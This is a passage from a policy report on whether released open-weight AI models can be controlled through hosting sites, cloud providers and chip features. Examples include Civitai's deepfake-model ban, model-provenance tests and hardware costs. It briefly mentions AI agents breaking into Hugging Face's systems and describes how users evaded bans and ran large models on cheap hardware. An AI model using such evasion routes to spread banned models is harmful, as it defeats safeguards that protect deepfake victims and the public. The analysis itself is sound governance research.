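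An old model can thus stay dangerous because new software has new flaws, and even a repair can give attackers information. But the same experiments also support the view that a model becomes less dangerous as it ages. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and deliver them faster. Developers can also run the open-weight model on their own code before release and repair the flaws it finds. Each of these measures would make GLM-5.3 less useful to an attacker, even though copies of it would remain available.

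Some organizations cannot update their software quickly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, and its chief executive argues that open-weight models can protect millions of others. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. An old model might become nearly useless against an up-to-date browser but remain dangerous to a hospital that runs five-year-old software.

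Other harms have no equivalent of a software update. A model that can make a convincing fake sexual image of somebody today will still be able to do so in ten years, and the victim can do little to make themselves harder to depict. Advice on making a pathogen would also remain useful unless vaccines, treatments or checks on the sale of materials improved. A government that expects old copies to become harmless therefore has to specify which defence will make them harmless.

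Old copies of a model can become more dangerous after release, as the hardware to run them gets cheaper and people train them further and find better ways to use them. R Street reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, matched some of Mythos's results with older open-weight models. Aisle did so by running many of them at once. Both firms searched the same code that Mythos had, which may have been easier than looking for flaws with no idea where to start. R Street concludes that restricting one model does not stop an ability from spreading. That is a good objection to relying on restrictions alone, but the defenders who used Mythos first still had time to fix flaws that the older models could otherwise have helped attackers find.

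## Model hosting sites and the search for copies of a banned model

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from a model host, usually Hugging Face, a company based in New York. A government could order Hugging Face to take a model down, just as British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay. The order would work best if few users looked elsewhere and if Hugging Face could recognise copies uploaded under other names. The best evidence on both points comes from image models made to depict celebrities and other real women, often for sexual pictures.

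### From the developer to the user's computer

A developer uploads the model's weights to the host, along with a page with its description and licence. The files often suit expensive data-centre processors, so somebody converts them into a format that software for home computers can load. That person usually also compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely, and uploads the result as a separate download. A user can then pick the model from a list in an app such as Ollama or LM Studio, which downloads and runs it.

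Both apps rely on llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov wrote in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on an ordinary processor. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, examined the 7,681 changes that its maintainers accepted over the next three years. By the end, llama.cpp could run 104 families of models. Among the 69 families with at least five changes each, the companies that made the models contributed only 6.7% of the changes, while llama.cpp's core team and people with no known employer contributed about two-thirds.

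In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team joined Hugging Face as employees. The company had already written the script that converts models from its site for use in llama.cpp, and a feature that lets llama.cpp download them directly. Lee and colleagues argue that Hugging Face is approaching what the sociologist Michel Callon called an "obligatory passage point", which others have to go through to get what they want.

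This convincingly describes the easiest route, but people can take others. Anyone may copy llama.cpp's code and maintain a separate version, and the program will load a file from any source. Also, the study counted changes to code, which don't show where users get their models. If the law required it, Hugging Face could delete a banned model, stop llama.cpp from fetching it, and refuse to add the code that a model with a new design needs. A few skilled programmers could undo all of this for themselves and anyone who found their version, but a person who only uses the list in an app might conclude that the model no longer existed.

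Downloads are also concentrated on a small share of models. Osborne, Ding and Kirk found in 2024 that 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads, and that over 70% had none. The site held about 1.2 million models at the end of that year, so nearly all downloads would have come from around 12,000 models. A host that wanted to keep a banned model away from most users could therefore start by checking the most downloaded models for copies.

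This concentration supports MacCarthy's view that a US ban could reach the services most people use. But he overstates the point when he writes that bad actors "would have to" use them, since China's Alibaba runs a rival host, ModelScope, and people shared LLaMA through BitTorrent. MacCarthy accepts that services outside American jurisdiction are the real gap, and hopes the United States and China will cooperate to close it.

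### What hosts already remove

Hugging Face wrote its first rules for models after a prank in 2022. The Swiss researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan, let it post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how the company had to improvise. Chief executive Clément Delangue first said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors run it with a click. The staff later blocked access completely.

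Since June 2023 Hugging Face has had a single content policy for models, data and comments. It forbids malware, sexual content made without the consent of the people represented, and anything that breaks the law or a model's licence. Developers can "gate" a model, so that users must accept the licence and share their contact details before downloading it. This gives the developer a record of who downloaded the files, but no control over how they use them.

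Another removal shows how much discretion a host has. In August 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that could apparently make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing, on the grounds that the licence of the software behind it prohibited political activities. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had asked for the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials had prompted the request. GitHub had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the files worldwide. Boyle's worry about governments working through private companies applies here, because a government can more easily get a model removed if the host enforces any licence a programmer writes.

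Most licences give a host much less to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, and 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which leave little room for such restrictions. A government that wanted hosts to remove a model would usually have to write the rule itself.

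It would also have to check that the host enforced the rule. Hugging Face lets people try models in small apps that run on its website. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine of the highest-ranked image-editing apps by asking each to undress an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven did so at the first request. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that only 3% of the tools in the audit had any moderation. The test used a single prompt and few apps, but anyone could have run it, and Hugging Face had banned such content for three years.

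Politicians reacted within days. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred Hugging Face to the European Commission and two French authorities. In Washington, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to the company about the findings. Hugging Face has staff and investors in places where governments can make demands of it, so its weak enforcement is poor evidence of what it would do under a legal order.

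### How Civitai came to ban models of real people

Civitai specialises in hosting image models, and until 2025 it was the main source of models that depict real people. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model on the site that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Some of the women they depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

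About 80% of these models were LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a general image model. Someone with a powerful home computer can make one quickly from a small set of photographs. Most people who offered to pay for custom work on Civitai wanted LoRAs, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026).

The study also compared Civitai with Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 fairly popular models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open-weight image models. On Civitai, 1,884 of the 10,191 models (18%) were meant to depict a real person, compared with 197 of 5,158 (4%) on Hugging Face. Across both sites, about 96% of the models of real people depicted women.

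The sites' rules may explain part of this difference. Hugging Face forbade content published without the consent of the people represented. Civitai forbade sexual or suggestive pictures of real people on its pages, but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by advertising a model with innocent pictures. Civitai also had a much larger community of hobbyists who made images, which alone could explain the difference.

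For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they could not say how many downloads led to sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", but the rules gave uploaders a reason not to advertise what a model was for.

Civitai then changed its rules to keep accepting card payments. In April 2025, under pressure from payment firms, it banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and made material depicting real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The changes did not satisfy the firms, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had lost its card processor and would stop taking card payments on 23 May.

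On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), said it had to do this within the week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a rival host, Tensor.Art, announced similar restrictions in July, called them temporary and also blamed payment firms.

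Payment firms had power over Civitai because it was a business that could not survive for long without card payments. They had very little power over the people who made the models. The "Celebrity" models had together earned about $1,500 in tips, so most of their makers were evidently not doing it for the money. As in the counterfeit drug trade, the card companies' rules reached further than the law. They also led Civitai to remove far more than sexual deepfakes, since the ban covered any depiction of a real person, including ones suitable for children.

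### What happened to the banned models

Many of the banned models soon reappeared on Hugging Face, whose own policy prohibited them. Civitai had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their work, and users had begun organising an archive earlier in May, when they saw that stricter rules were coming. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models. Transformer reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that it sent Hugging Face the addresses of some deepfake models on the site, and that the company removed some but not all of them.

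The 5,000 copies are about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai five months earlier. The true share is probably lower, because people had been adding almost 2,400 such models a month in late 2024. Other copies may have gone elsewhere, and the archivists presumably saved the models people wanted most. Still, the ban seems to have removed most of these models from the large public sites while leaving many available to people who knew where to look.

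A larger study shows the same thing with other harmful image models. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hosts for models whose descriptions advertised something that the hosts' rules restrict, and found 23,947. Three-quarters were for sexual images and many infringed copyright, but only 935 were for depicting real people. The day after Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, somebody copied a large batch of these models from Civitai to an archive site that publishes no content rules. Of the harmful models the study later found on the archive, 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai.

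The 935 models in this study and the 34,439 on Civitai in 2024 come from different search methods, so the gap between them does not show that a ban eliminated nearly all of the models. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model with a certain tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for words such as "nudify" and would have missed a model labeled only with a woman's name. Neither study measured how many sexual images people made before and after the ban, which matters most to the women in them.

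The archive also depends on companies that a regulator can reach. For many models, it stores no files and instead links to copies on other sites. For about a quarter of its harmful models, Wang and colleagues traced such copies to Hugging Face, where just 424 accounts had uploaded them. Hugging Face could close those accounts quickly. The archivists might then open new accounts or pay for storage elsewhere, but they would have to do so each time copies were removed, and each removal would break the archive's links.

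Some people no longer rely on public sites. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make sexual deepfakes in private as the legal risks of sharing them have grown. A host can't remove a model that nobody uploads. But a model kept private reaches fewer people than a published one, and the most popular models on Civitai had each reached thousands.

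### The British offence for models that produce child abuse images

In February 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which would make some models illegal to own. A person who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse could go to prison for up to five years. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and the House of Lords was still considering it at the end of that year.

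An offence of possession covers copies that hosting sites cannot remove. Police who seize a computer for some other reason can charge its owner over a banned model they find on it, but the offence will rarely help them discover a model that someone keeps quietly at home. The offence applies only to tools made or adapted for the banned use, so it does not outlaw a general image model merely because a criminal could misuse it.

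Hosts already treat such models more strictly than others. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload them and was removing another five to ten a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic images of children and took this as evidence that hosts can enforce a rule when they try. But in a later study, Wang and colleagues' automated classifier put 1,105 models on the eight hosts in a category for sexual content involving minors. The two results may be compatible, because the later category was not limited to photorealistic images.

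Testing these models can itself be illegal. A host can check whether an app will undress an adult by trying it on an artificial picture, but in Britain it is a crime to make an image of child abuse, even to test a model. In November 2025 the government proposed to let authorised bodies, including AI developers and child protection charities, carry out such tests. Without such permission, a host has to judge a model by its description, its training data or its resemblance to a model that somebody has already identified.

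### Recognising a copy

A host that wants to remove a banned model can start by looking for exact copies using fingerprints, which are short strings of characters that a standard formula computes from files. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Websites already use shared lists of fingerprints to find known images of child abuse, and Wang and colleagues propose that model hosts do the same for models that break the hosts' rules.

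Fingerprint matching would catch many re-uploads, since people who archive models generally want to preserve them unchanged. But it would miss many copies that nobody had tried to disguise, because converting a model for llama.cpp or compressing it produces a file with a different fingerprint. The version of a banned model that most people could run at home might therefore never match the original's fingerprint.

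The description on a model's page is the next thing to check. In the *Monet* study, 92% of the harmful models stated which general model they were based on. Uploaders state this because a LoRA works properly only with the model it was made for. If hosts began removing everything that named a banned model on its page, uploaders would presumably stop giving the name, but then fewer people would find their models or know how to use them.

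To find a derivative of a banned model when the uploader doesn't disclose its origin, a host needs to test whether one model was made from another. Models trained from separate random starting weights end up with very different weights, even if they behave alike. Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative stays measurably close to its parent. Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang used this similarity to test for common origin in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Their method calculates how likely it is that two separately trained models would be as similar as the pair being tested. They tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, and it identified every pair with a common origin.

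Another kind of test needs only the models' answers. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), gave pairs of models the same prompts and counted how often they chose the same next word. If a model matched the suspected parent much more often than unrelated models did, the test classified it as a derivative. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. A regulator could use a test like this on an inference provider that would not say which model it was running.

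These models had at most four billion weights, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's, and most of their makers had not been trying to hide anything. Results would be worse against people who were. Error rates from an experiment can also mislead when a host applies the test to its whole collection, where very few of the models derive from a banned one. Suppose a host has two million models, 5,000 of which derive from a banned one, and its test finds 85% of those 5,000.

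| Share of unrelated models that the test wrongly flags | Derivatives flagged | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,250 | 19,950 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 4,250 | 1,995 | 68% |
| 0.01% | 4,250 | About 200 | 96% |

If a test wrongly flags one unrelated model in a hundred, more than four-fifths of the models it flags here would be unrelated to the banned model. A host that deleted every flagged model automatically would destroy the work of thousands of developers. It could avoid most of these wrongful deletions by testing only popular models, comparing the weights of any flagged model with those of the banned one, and letting uploaders appeal. Comparing weights is more reliable than the first test, and hosts can do it because they have the files, as long as the two models have similar enough designs.

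The law would also have to say which relationships to K3 count. A small model trained on K3's answers might have much of its skill but none of its weights, so it would not be a derivative model in the usual sense. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose such influences in any standard way. Excluding these models would make a ban easier to apply but allow some of K3's abilities to spread, while including them might extend the ban to a large share of the models on any host, because many developers train on other models' answers.

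Testing whether one model descends from another does little to help a host find models made for sexual deepfakes. The underlying image model is usually lawful and has thousands of harmless derivatives, so the host has to find out what a particular add-on is for. It can check the name, sample pictures and training data, or run the model. In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests apps on Hugging Face and identifies those that will produce sexual images of people without their consent, and Hugging Face could presumably build a better one.

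### Who would still get the model

If the United States ordered Hugging Face to remove Kimi K3 and its derivatives, most American companies would probably stop downloading the model, even if they knew of another source. They have lawyers, and their customers may ask which models they use. Hobbyists would have less to fear, but many would choose another model on the site. The order would therefore reduce the use of K3 much more than it would reduce access to similar capabilities.

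People who specifically wanted K3 could visit ModelScope, which takes no more skill than visiting Hugging Face. Blocking pirate sites worked better when it covered many sites at once. An American order would likewise work much better if China's government gave ModelScope the same order, or if American internet providers blocked ModelScope. Without either, the ban would depend on people not bothering to look, or on a penalty for downloading.

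Copies would also survive on private drives, and the Civitai case shows that a few volunteers can keep files available to everyone else. This may be harder with a very large model. If the 5,000 models that users moved to Hugging Face were about 200 megabytes each, they would take up one terabyte in total, less than K3 alone. Anyone offering K3 to the public would need a lot of storage and a fast connection, and would be easier to notice. But K3 is far more valuable than any LoRA, and many companies and universities around the world already have it.

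Timing would also affect the result. Civitai's users started copying before the ban because they could see it coming, and a government that publicly debates banning a model gives everyone the same opportunity. Hosts could do more about the next model if they received an order before its release, because there would be no copies yet to re-upload. The developer could still publish it on ModelScope or through BitTorrent.

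Banning a model from hosting sites is therefore much better suited to sexual deepfakes than to a danger that a few experts could cause. When Civitai removed its models, they became harder to find for people who had only been browsing. A well-funded criminal group would need to find only one copy of K3, though it would still need machines powerful enough to run it.

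## The hardware and cloud services needed to run a released model

A two-terabyte drive can store Kimi K3, but running the model at a reasonable speed also requires enough fast memory to hold it. Few people own a computer with that much memory, so most K3 users probably depend on companies that do, and governments can regulate those companies. How long such regulation remains useful depends on hardware prices and on how quickly smaller models gain the same abilities.

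### How much memory a model needs

Developers usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which for this purpose are the same thing as its weights. A rule of thumb gives the memory they take up:

memory in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes (GB) of memory. It fits on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming graphics card, which has 32 GB. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 500 GB, which would fill more than fifteen of these cards.

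By this rule, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. They actually take up 1.56 terabytes, partly because Moonshot stored some of them with 16 bits. Running a model also takes about 20% more memory than storing it, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Long inputs add to this. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed an extra 123 GB to handle the longest text it could accept.

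The K3 setup guide from vLLM, a program for running models in data centres, uses two linked machines with Nvidia H200 processors. Each machine normally holds eight H200s with 141 GB of memory apiece, so the pair has about 2.3 terabytes. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H200 at about $32,000 in early 2025, so sixteen would have cost about $512,000, excluding servers, electricity and maintenance. Moonshot itself recommended 64 or more processors, according to the cloud company Northflank (2026), presumably for a service with many customers.

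Buying this equipment makes little financial sense for one person. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output (a token is usually a short word or part of a longer one). At that price, $512,000 would have bought about 34 billion tokens, which would take more than 50 years to generate at 20 tokens a second. Banks and criminals might still want their own machines to keep their requests private.

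### Whether a cheap computer can run a very large model

Enthusiasts sometimes claim that anyone can now run the largest models on an ordinary computer, which is partly true. K3 and many other large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token requires only some of the weights. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2, uses only 16 GB of its 500 GB of weights per token, according to the magazine Pipeline. The computer still needs access to all the weights, because the next token may require different ones, but a program can leave them on the computer's drive and load only the ones it needs.

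In March 2026 the programmer Dan Woods used this method to run a model with 397 billion parameters on a laptop with 48 GB of memory, as Willison (2026) reported in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*. Willison also reported that within a week other people had run the same model on an iPhone and a trillion-parameter model on a laptop with 96 GB.

Running a model from a drive is slow, however. Even in an ordinary setup, moving weights from memory to the processor often takes longer than calculating with them, as Lee and colleagues explain, and a drive is much slower than memory. In Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri*, the tester used Colibrì, a free program, to run the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2 from a drive. About 11 GB of the weights in use change from one token to the next, and the drive could read about 3 GB a second,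 so loading all of them would have taken nearly four seconds per token. Keeping the most used weights in memory and skipping the least important ones reduced the total time to 2.4 seconds per token.

Colibrì's creator used a much weaker computer, with 25 GB of memory, which took 10 to 20 seconds per token, according to Tom's Hardware's *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*. By contrast, SlavikF's *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5* describes a workstation with an RTX 5090 and 384 GB of ordinary memory that held all of GLM-5.2 in compressed form and produced about four tokens a second.

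| Model and its parameters | Computer | Tokens per second | Time to write 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion | PC with 25 GB of memory | 0.05–0.1 | 8–17 hours |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion | Desktop with 128 GB | 0.42 | 2 hours |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion | RTX 5090 and 384 GB | 4.2 | 12 minutes |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | iPhone | 0.6 | 83 minutes |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | Laptop with 48 GB | 5.5 | 9 minutes |
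| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Desktop with 128 GB | 33.5 | 90 seconds |

Tom's Hardware puts the speed needed for real-time use at 20 to 30 tokens a second, which only the small model in the last row reaches. The claim about cheap computers therefore holds for someone who can leave a question running overnight, but not for someone who wants to hold a conversation or have the model work through a long task. The figures come from individual tests with different settings and degrees of compression, so small differences between them mean little.

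Heavier compression also saves memory. Unsloth's *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally* offers a version of K3 that takes up 594 GB. It produces the same next token as the original about 79% of the time, compared with about 90% for an 861 GB version. Unsloth, which makes these versions, calls the smallest one "surprisingly usable", but an agent that takes thousands of steps has many chances to make a mistake.

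Even the smallest version needs 610 GB of memory. Unsloth suggests an Apple Mac Studio connected to a second device with 128 GB, which would be enough only if the Mac had 512 GB. Apple stopped selling the 512 GB Mac Studio in March 2026, probably because of a worldwide memory shortage, according to MacRumors (2026). The largest Mac Studio still on sale had 256 GB.

### Who runs open-weight models

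People use language models mostly through cloud services, as Lee and colleagues note, but there is no good count of how they use open-weight models. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use and 4% of the revenue. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many inference providers, the investor Tomasz Tunguz found that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens he could classify (Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*).

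OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch often, which probably explains most of the difference. Tunguz warns that open models are still a fraction of all inference. The data also cannot show how many people run models on their own or rented machines, because the data cover only requests sent through OpenRouter.

*Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, SlashData's survey of 1,494 software developers in May 2026, found that 79% of those adding AI to their applications used open models. Only 51% of these users ran open models in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers complained that open models were hard to deploy and maintain and that the infrastructure was hard to manage, but they seldom complained about the models' performance. Large companies were hardly more likely than small ones to get open models into a product, so money alone does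 not seem to solve the problem. The survey did not separate developers who used an inference provider from those who ran a model themselves.

A rule for inference providers would have to cover many companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reported that OpenRouter was sending requests to more than 60 providers. On 26 August 2026, OpenRouter listed 103, of which 82 had measurable use, according to Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026). Some of these sell only their own closed models, but the market is still much less concentrated than payment processing for spam-advertised shops, where three banks handled most payments. If one provider dropped K3, OpenRouter could send the next request to another, and the customer might not notice. A regulator would do better to give all American providers the same order, or to include OpenRouter itself, which is an American company.

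There are fewer alternatives further up the supply chain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found public cloud data centres with AI processors in only 30 countries. The United States and China had nearly as many of these sites as all the other countries combined. Many of the sites elsewhere also belong to American companies, which are subject to American law.

### What cloud companies could be required to do

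A government could require cloud companies to check who their customers are, refuse to run listed models, and report unusually large jobs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that fifteen already have a basis in commercial products. Providers count tokens for billing, link requests to an account, record which region handled them, and limit how fast each customer can send them. OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse, although it lets approved customers opt out.

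Ansari's evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, which have large compliance departments. A small company that rents processors and sells cheap access to K3 may have far fewer compliance measures in place. None of the twenty methods was adequate against a provider with the resources of a hostile state, because such a provider could lie about what it was running.

How much a company knows also depends on what it sells. An inference provider that offers K3 knows it is running the model and can remove it the same day. A cloud company that rents out whole machines knows who pays, how many processors they use and for how long, but usually does not look at what they run. It could forbid K3 in its contracts and close accounts when it found violations. It would have trouble identifying K3 users by order size, because many lawful customers also rent sixteen H200s.

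Identity checks have a similar weakness. They are modeled on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who opens an account. Ansari points out that a training run involves a large, identifiable customer, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them automatic. A person with false documents or stolen accounts can spread requests across several providers so that none of them sees anything unusual. The checks would still make it riskier to use a provider for a crime, because the police could ask for the records afterwards.

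In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the Biden order on which the training reports were based, though the identity checks rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a separate bill that would let the department apply export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips through the cloud. In September 2026 Ansari still described customer identification by cloud companies as a measure researchers were urging the government to adopt. The American, European and British rules on powerful models that Ansari reviewed set thresholds for training but no duties for inference.

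Even the full set of duties would miss people who run a model offline on their own machines, because there is no shared point at which to monitor them. Ansari does not rate methods for controlling this use and treats it as a gap that the other methods cannot cover.

Gomes argues that restrictions could widen this gap by driving people away from clouds, where some auditing is possible, to places where nobody is watching. The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that buyers will break the law to get good hardware. Gomes also mentions a survey in which 69% of cybersecurity managers knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but it mostly concerns public websites, which are hosted services. Neither measures how many people would start running models at home if the clouds refused them.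 With a model as large as K3, most people would find it much easier to switch to another model or a foreign provider than to run it at home. Gomes's warning is more persuasive for small models, which people could easily move to a home computer.

### How quickly capabilities reach cheaper hardware

The best estimate, from Epoch AI, is that a new capability takes 6 to 12 months to reach home computers. Epoch compared the best closed models with open-weight models small enough to run on one top gaming card. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% when it came out seven months earlier.

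The data end in August 2025, and Epoch AI warns that developers of small models may be more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. If the estimate still holds, a rule on cloud companies alone would keep a new ability off home computers for less than a year after it first appeared in a closed model.

Some practitioners expect a longer delay. In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that in about 18 months, one RTX 5090 would be able to run a model as good as GLM-5.2. Since GLM-5.2 was itself some months behind the best closed models, home computers would then be around two years behind them. This is one engineer's forecast about one model, but it could be right because GLM-5.2 is valued for long programming tasks, and the ability to do those may be harder to fit into a small model than the ability to answer science questions.

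The strongest open-weight models keep getting bigger, which pushes the newest abilities further out of reach of people without a data centre. The largest LLaMA model of 2023 had 65 billion parameters, and K3 has about 43 times as many. But the cost of any given ability falls fast. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Any advantage regulators get from expensive hardware therefore applies mainly to the newest models, and is temporary for each of them.

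Hardware has lately become more expensive, which helps regulators. Epoch AI's estimate assumed that an RTX 5090 cost under $2,500. By September 2026 the cheapest one in Germany cost more than €5,200, about two and a half times the official price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. Higher prices may deter hobbyists, and they push more people to rent machines from companies that a government can regulate. But a shortage can end, and €5,200 is not much to a criminal business. Millions of people also bought suitable cards before prices rose.

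### One answer or a thousand agents

The amount of computing power that misuse requires varies widely. If someone wanted instructions for making a weapon, about 3,000 tokens long, the 128 GB desktop computer in the table could generate them in two hours, and the 25 GB PC could do it overnight. The person might need to ask many follow-up questions, and would still have to obtain materials and get the procedure to work. But slow hardware offers little protection if the main thing the person lacks is one piece of advice.

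Running a thousand agents at once, each writing 20 tokens a second, would take nearly 4,800 workstations like the one with the RTX 5090. A data centre can do it far more efficiently because it can load a set of weights once and use them for many requests at the same time. Anyone attempting this would probably have to rent machines or own a data centre, and either would be expensive and fairly conspicuous.

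Cyberattacks can fall anywhere between these two. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Even at K3's price, $46 would buy about three million tokens of output, which would take the RTX 5090 workstation more than a week to generate. An inference provider could generate them in hours, so an attacker in a hurry has good reason to use one, which gives the provider a chance to notice the attack. But the provider may not be able to tell it from a lawful security test, and a patient attacker might accept the wait.

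Large-scale fraud can take little computing power. The desktop in the last row of the table generates 33.5 tokens a second with a small model, so it could write a hundred thousand 300-token messages (30 million tokens) in about ten days. Image models for sexual deepfakes already run on home graphics cards. Rules on computing power therefore do little about some of the harms that rules on model hosts address best.

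### Controls built into the chips

If cloud companies cannot reach private machines, a government might try to build controls into their processors, as New York and California plan to do with 3D printers. Gomes lists several proposals. A chip could check its own location, to reveal whether someone had smuggled it abroad. It could produce a signed record of the software it was running (attestation), or limit how much computing it would do for software without such a record. Gomes suggests this limit as a defence against large-scale misuse in biology and cyberattacks. Because it restricts the amount of computing, it could hinder someone running a thousand agents but not someone who needs a single answer from a model.

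The location check has advanced furthest, because it would also help enforce the export controls meant to limit training in China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to be able to verify their location. Nvidia said in December 2025 it had built optional software that could do this. Gomes (2026) still presents such checks as a proposal. They would help find smuggled chips, but would not reveal which models ordinary owners were running on theirs.

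An attempt to restrict what people do with gaming cards has already failed. To keep cards available for gamers, Nvidia released one in February 2021, the RTX 3060, that slowed down when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A month later the company accidentally published software that removed the limit, and in 2022 a mining company released a program that fully bypassed it on most later cards. Mining is a simple, repetitive calculation. A chip would have more trouble distinguishing a banned AI model from a permitted one, or from the AI that many games use to improve their graphics. A restriction on AI models would also apply only to new chips, and old ones last for years.

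These controls could also do harm even if they worked. A chip that reports what its owner runs could help a government find dissidents or journalists who use a private model because they do not trust a hosted one. A hacker or hostile state could disable a hospital's processors with a remote switch meant for use against criminals. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches and backdoors, comparing them to the Clipper Chip of the 1990s. Chinese officials had just summoned the company over suspected tracking in the chips it sold in China, so American manufacturers could lose customers abroad if such controls were mandatory. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the argument could still be right.

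Monitoring by cloud companies raises the same problem in a milder form. Ansari notes that checking individual requests intrudes on privacy much more than checking training runs does, because people put medical, legal and business secrets into their questions. A government that could demand records of these requests would learn those secrets as well as which model someone had used.

Researchers have proposed ways to limit the intrusion. Attestation could in principle let a company prove which model it was running without revealing customers' questions. Ansari thinks that the secure hardware for this exists but that cloud companies would need two or three years to build it into their inference services. A mathematical proof that needs no trusted chip is further off. Companies could also show officials only totals, such as the number of processors a customer used, unless a court approved a closer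 look, and could delete the records after a fixed period.

A simpler limit is to exempt small-scale AI computing, as Sastry and colleagues propose in a 2024 paper. They favour some controls on computing power and want regular reviews of which hardware the rules cover. With the exemption, the rules would apply mainly to data centres, and someone with a gaming card would not have to report to anyone. But the exemption would also cover someone seeking one dangerous answer from a small model.

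## Control before the weights are published

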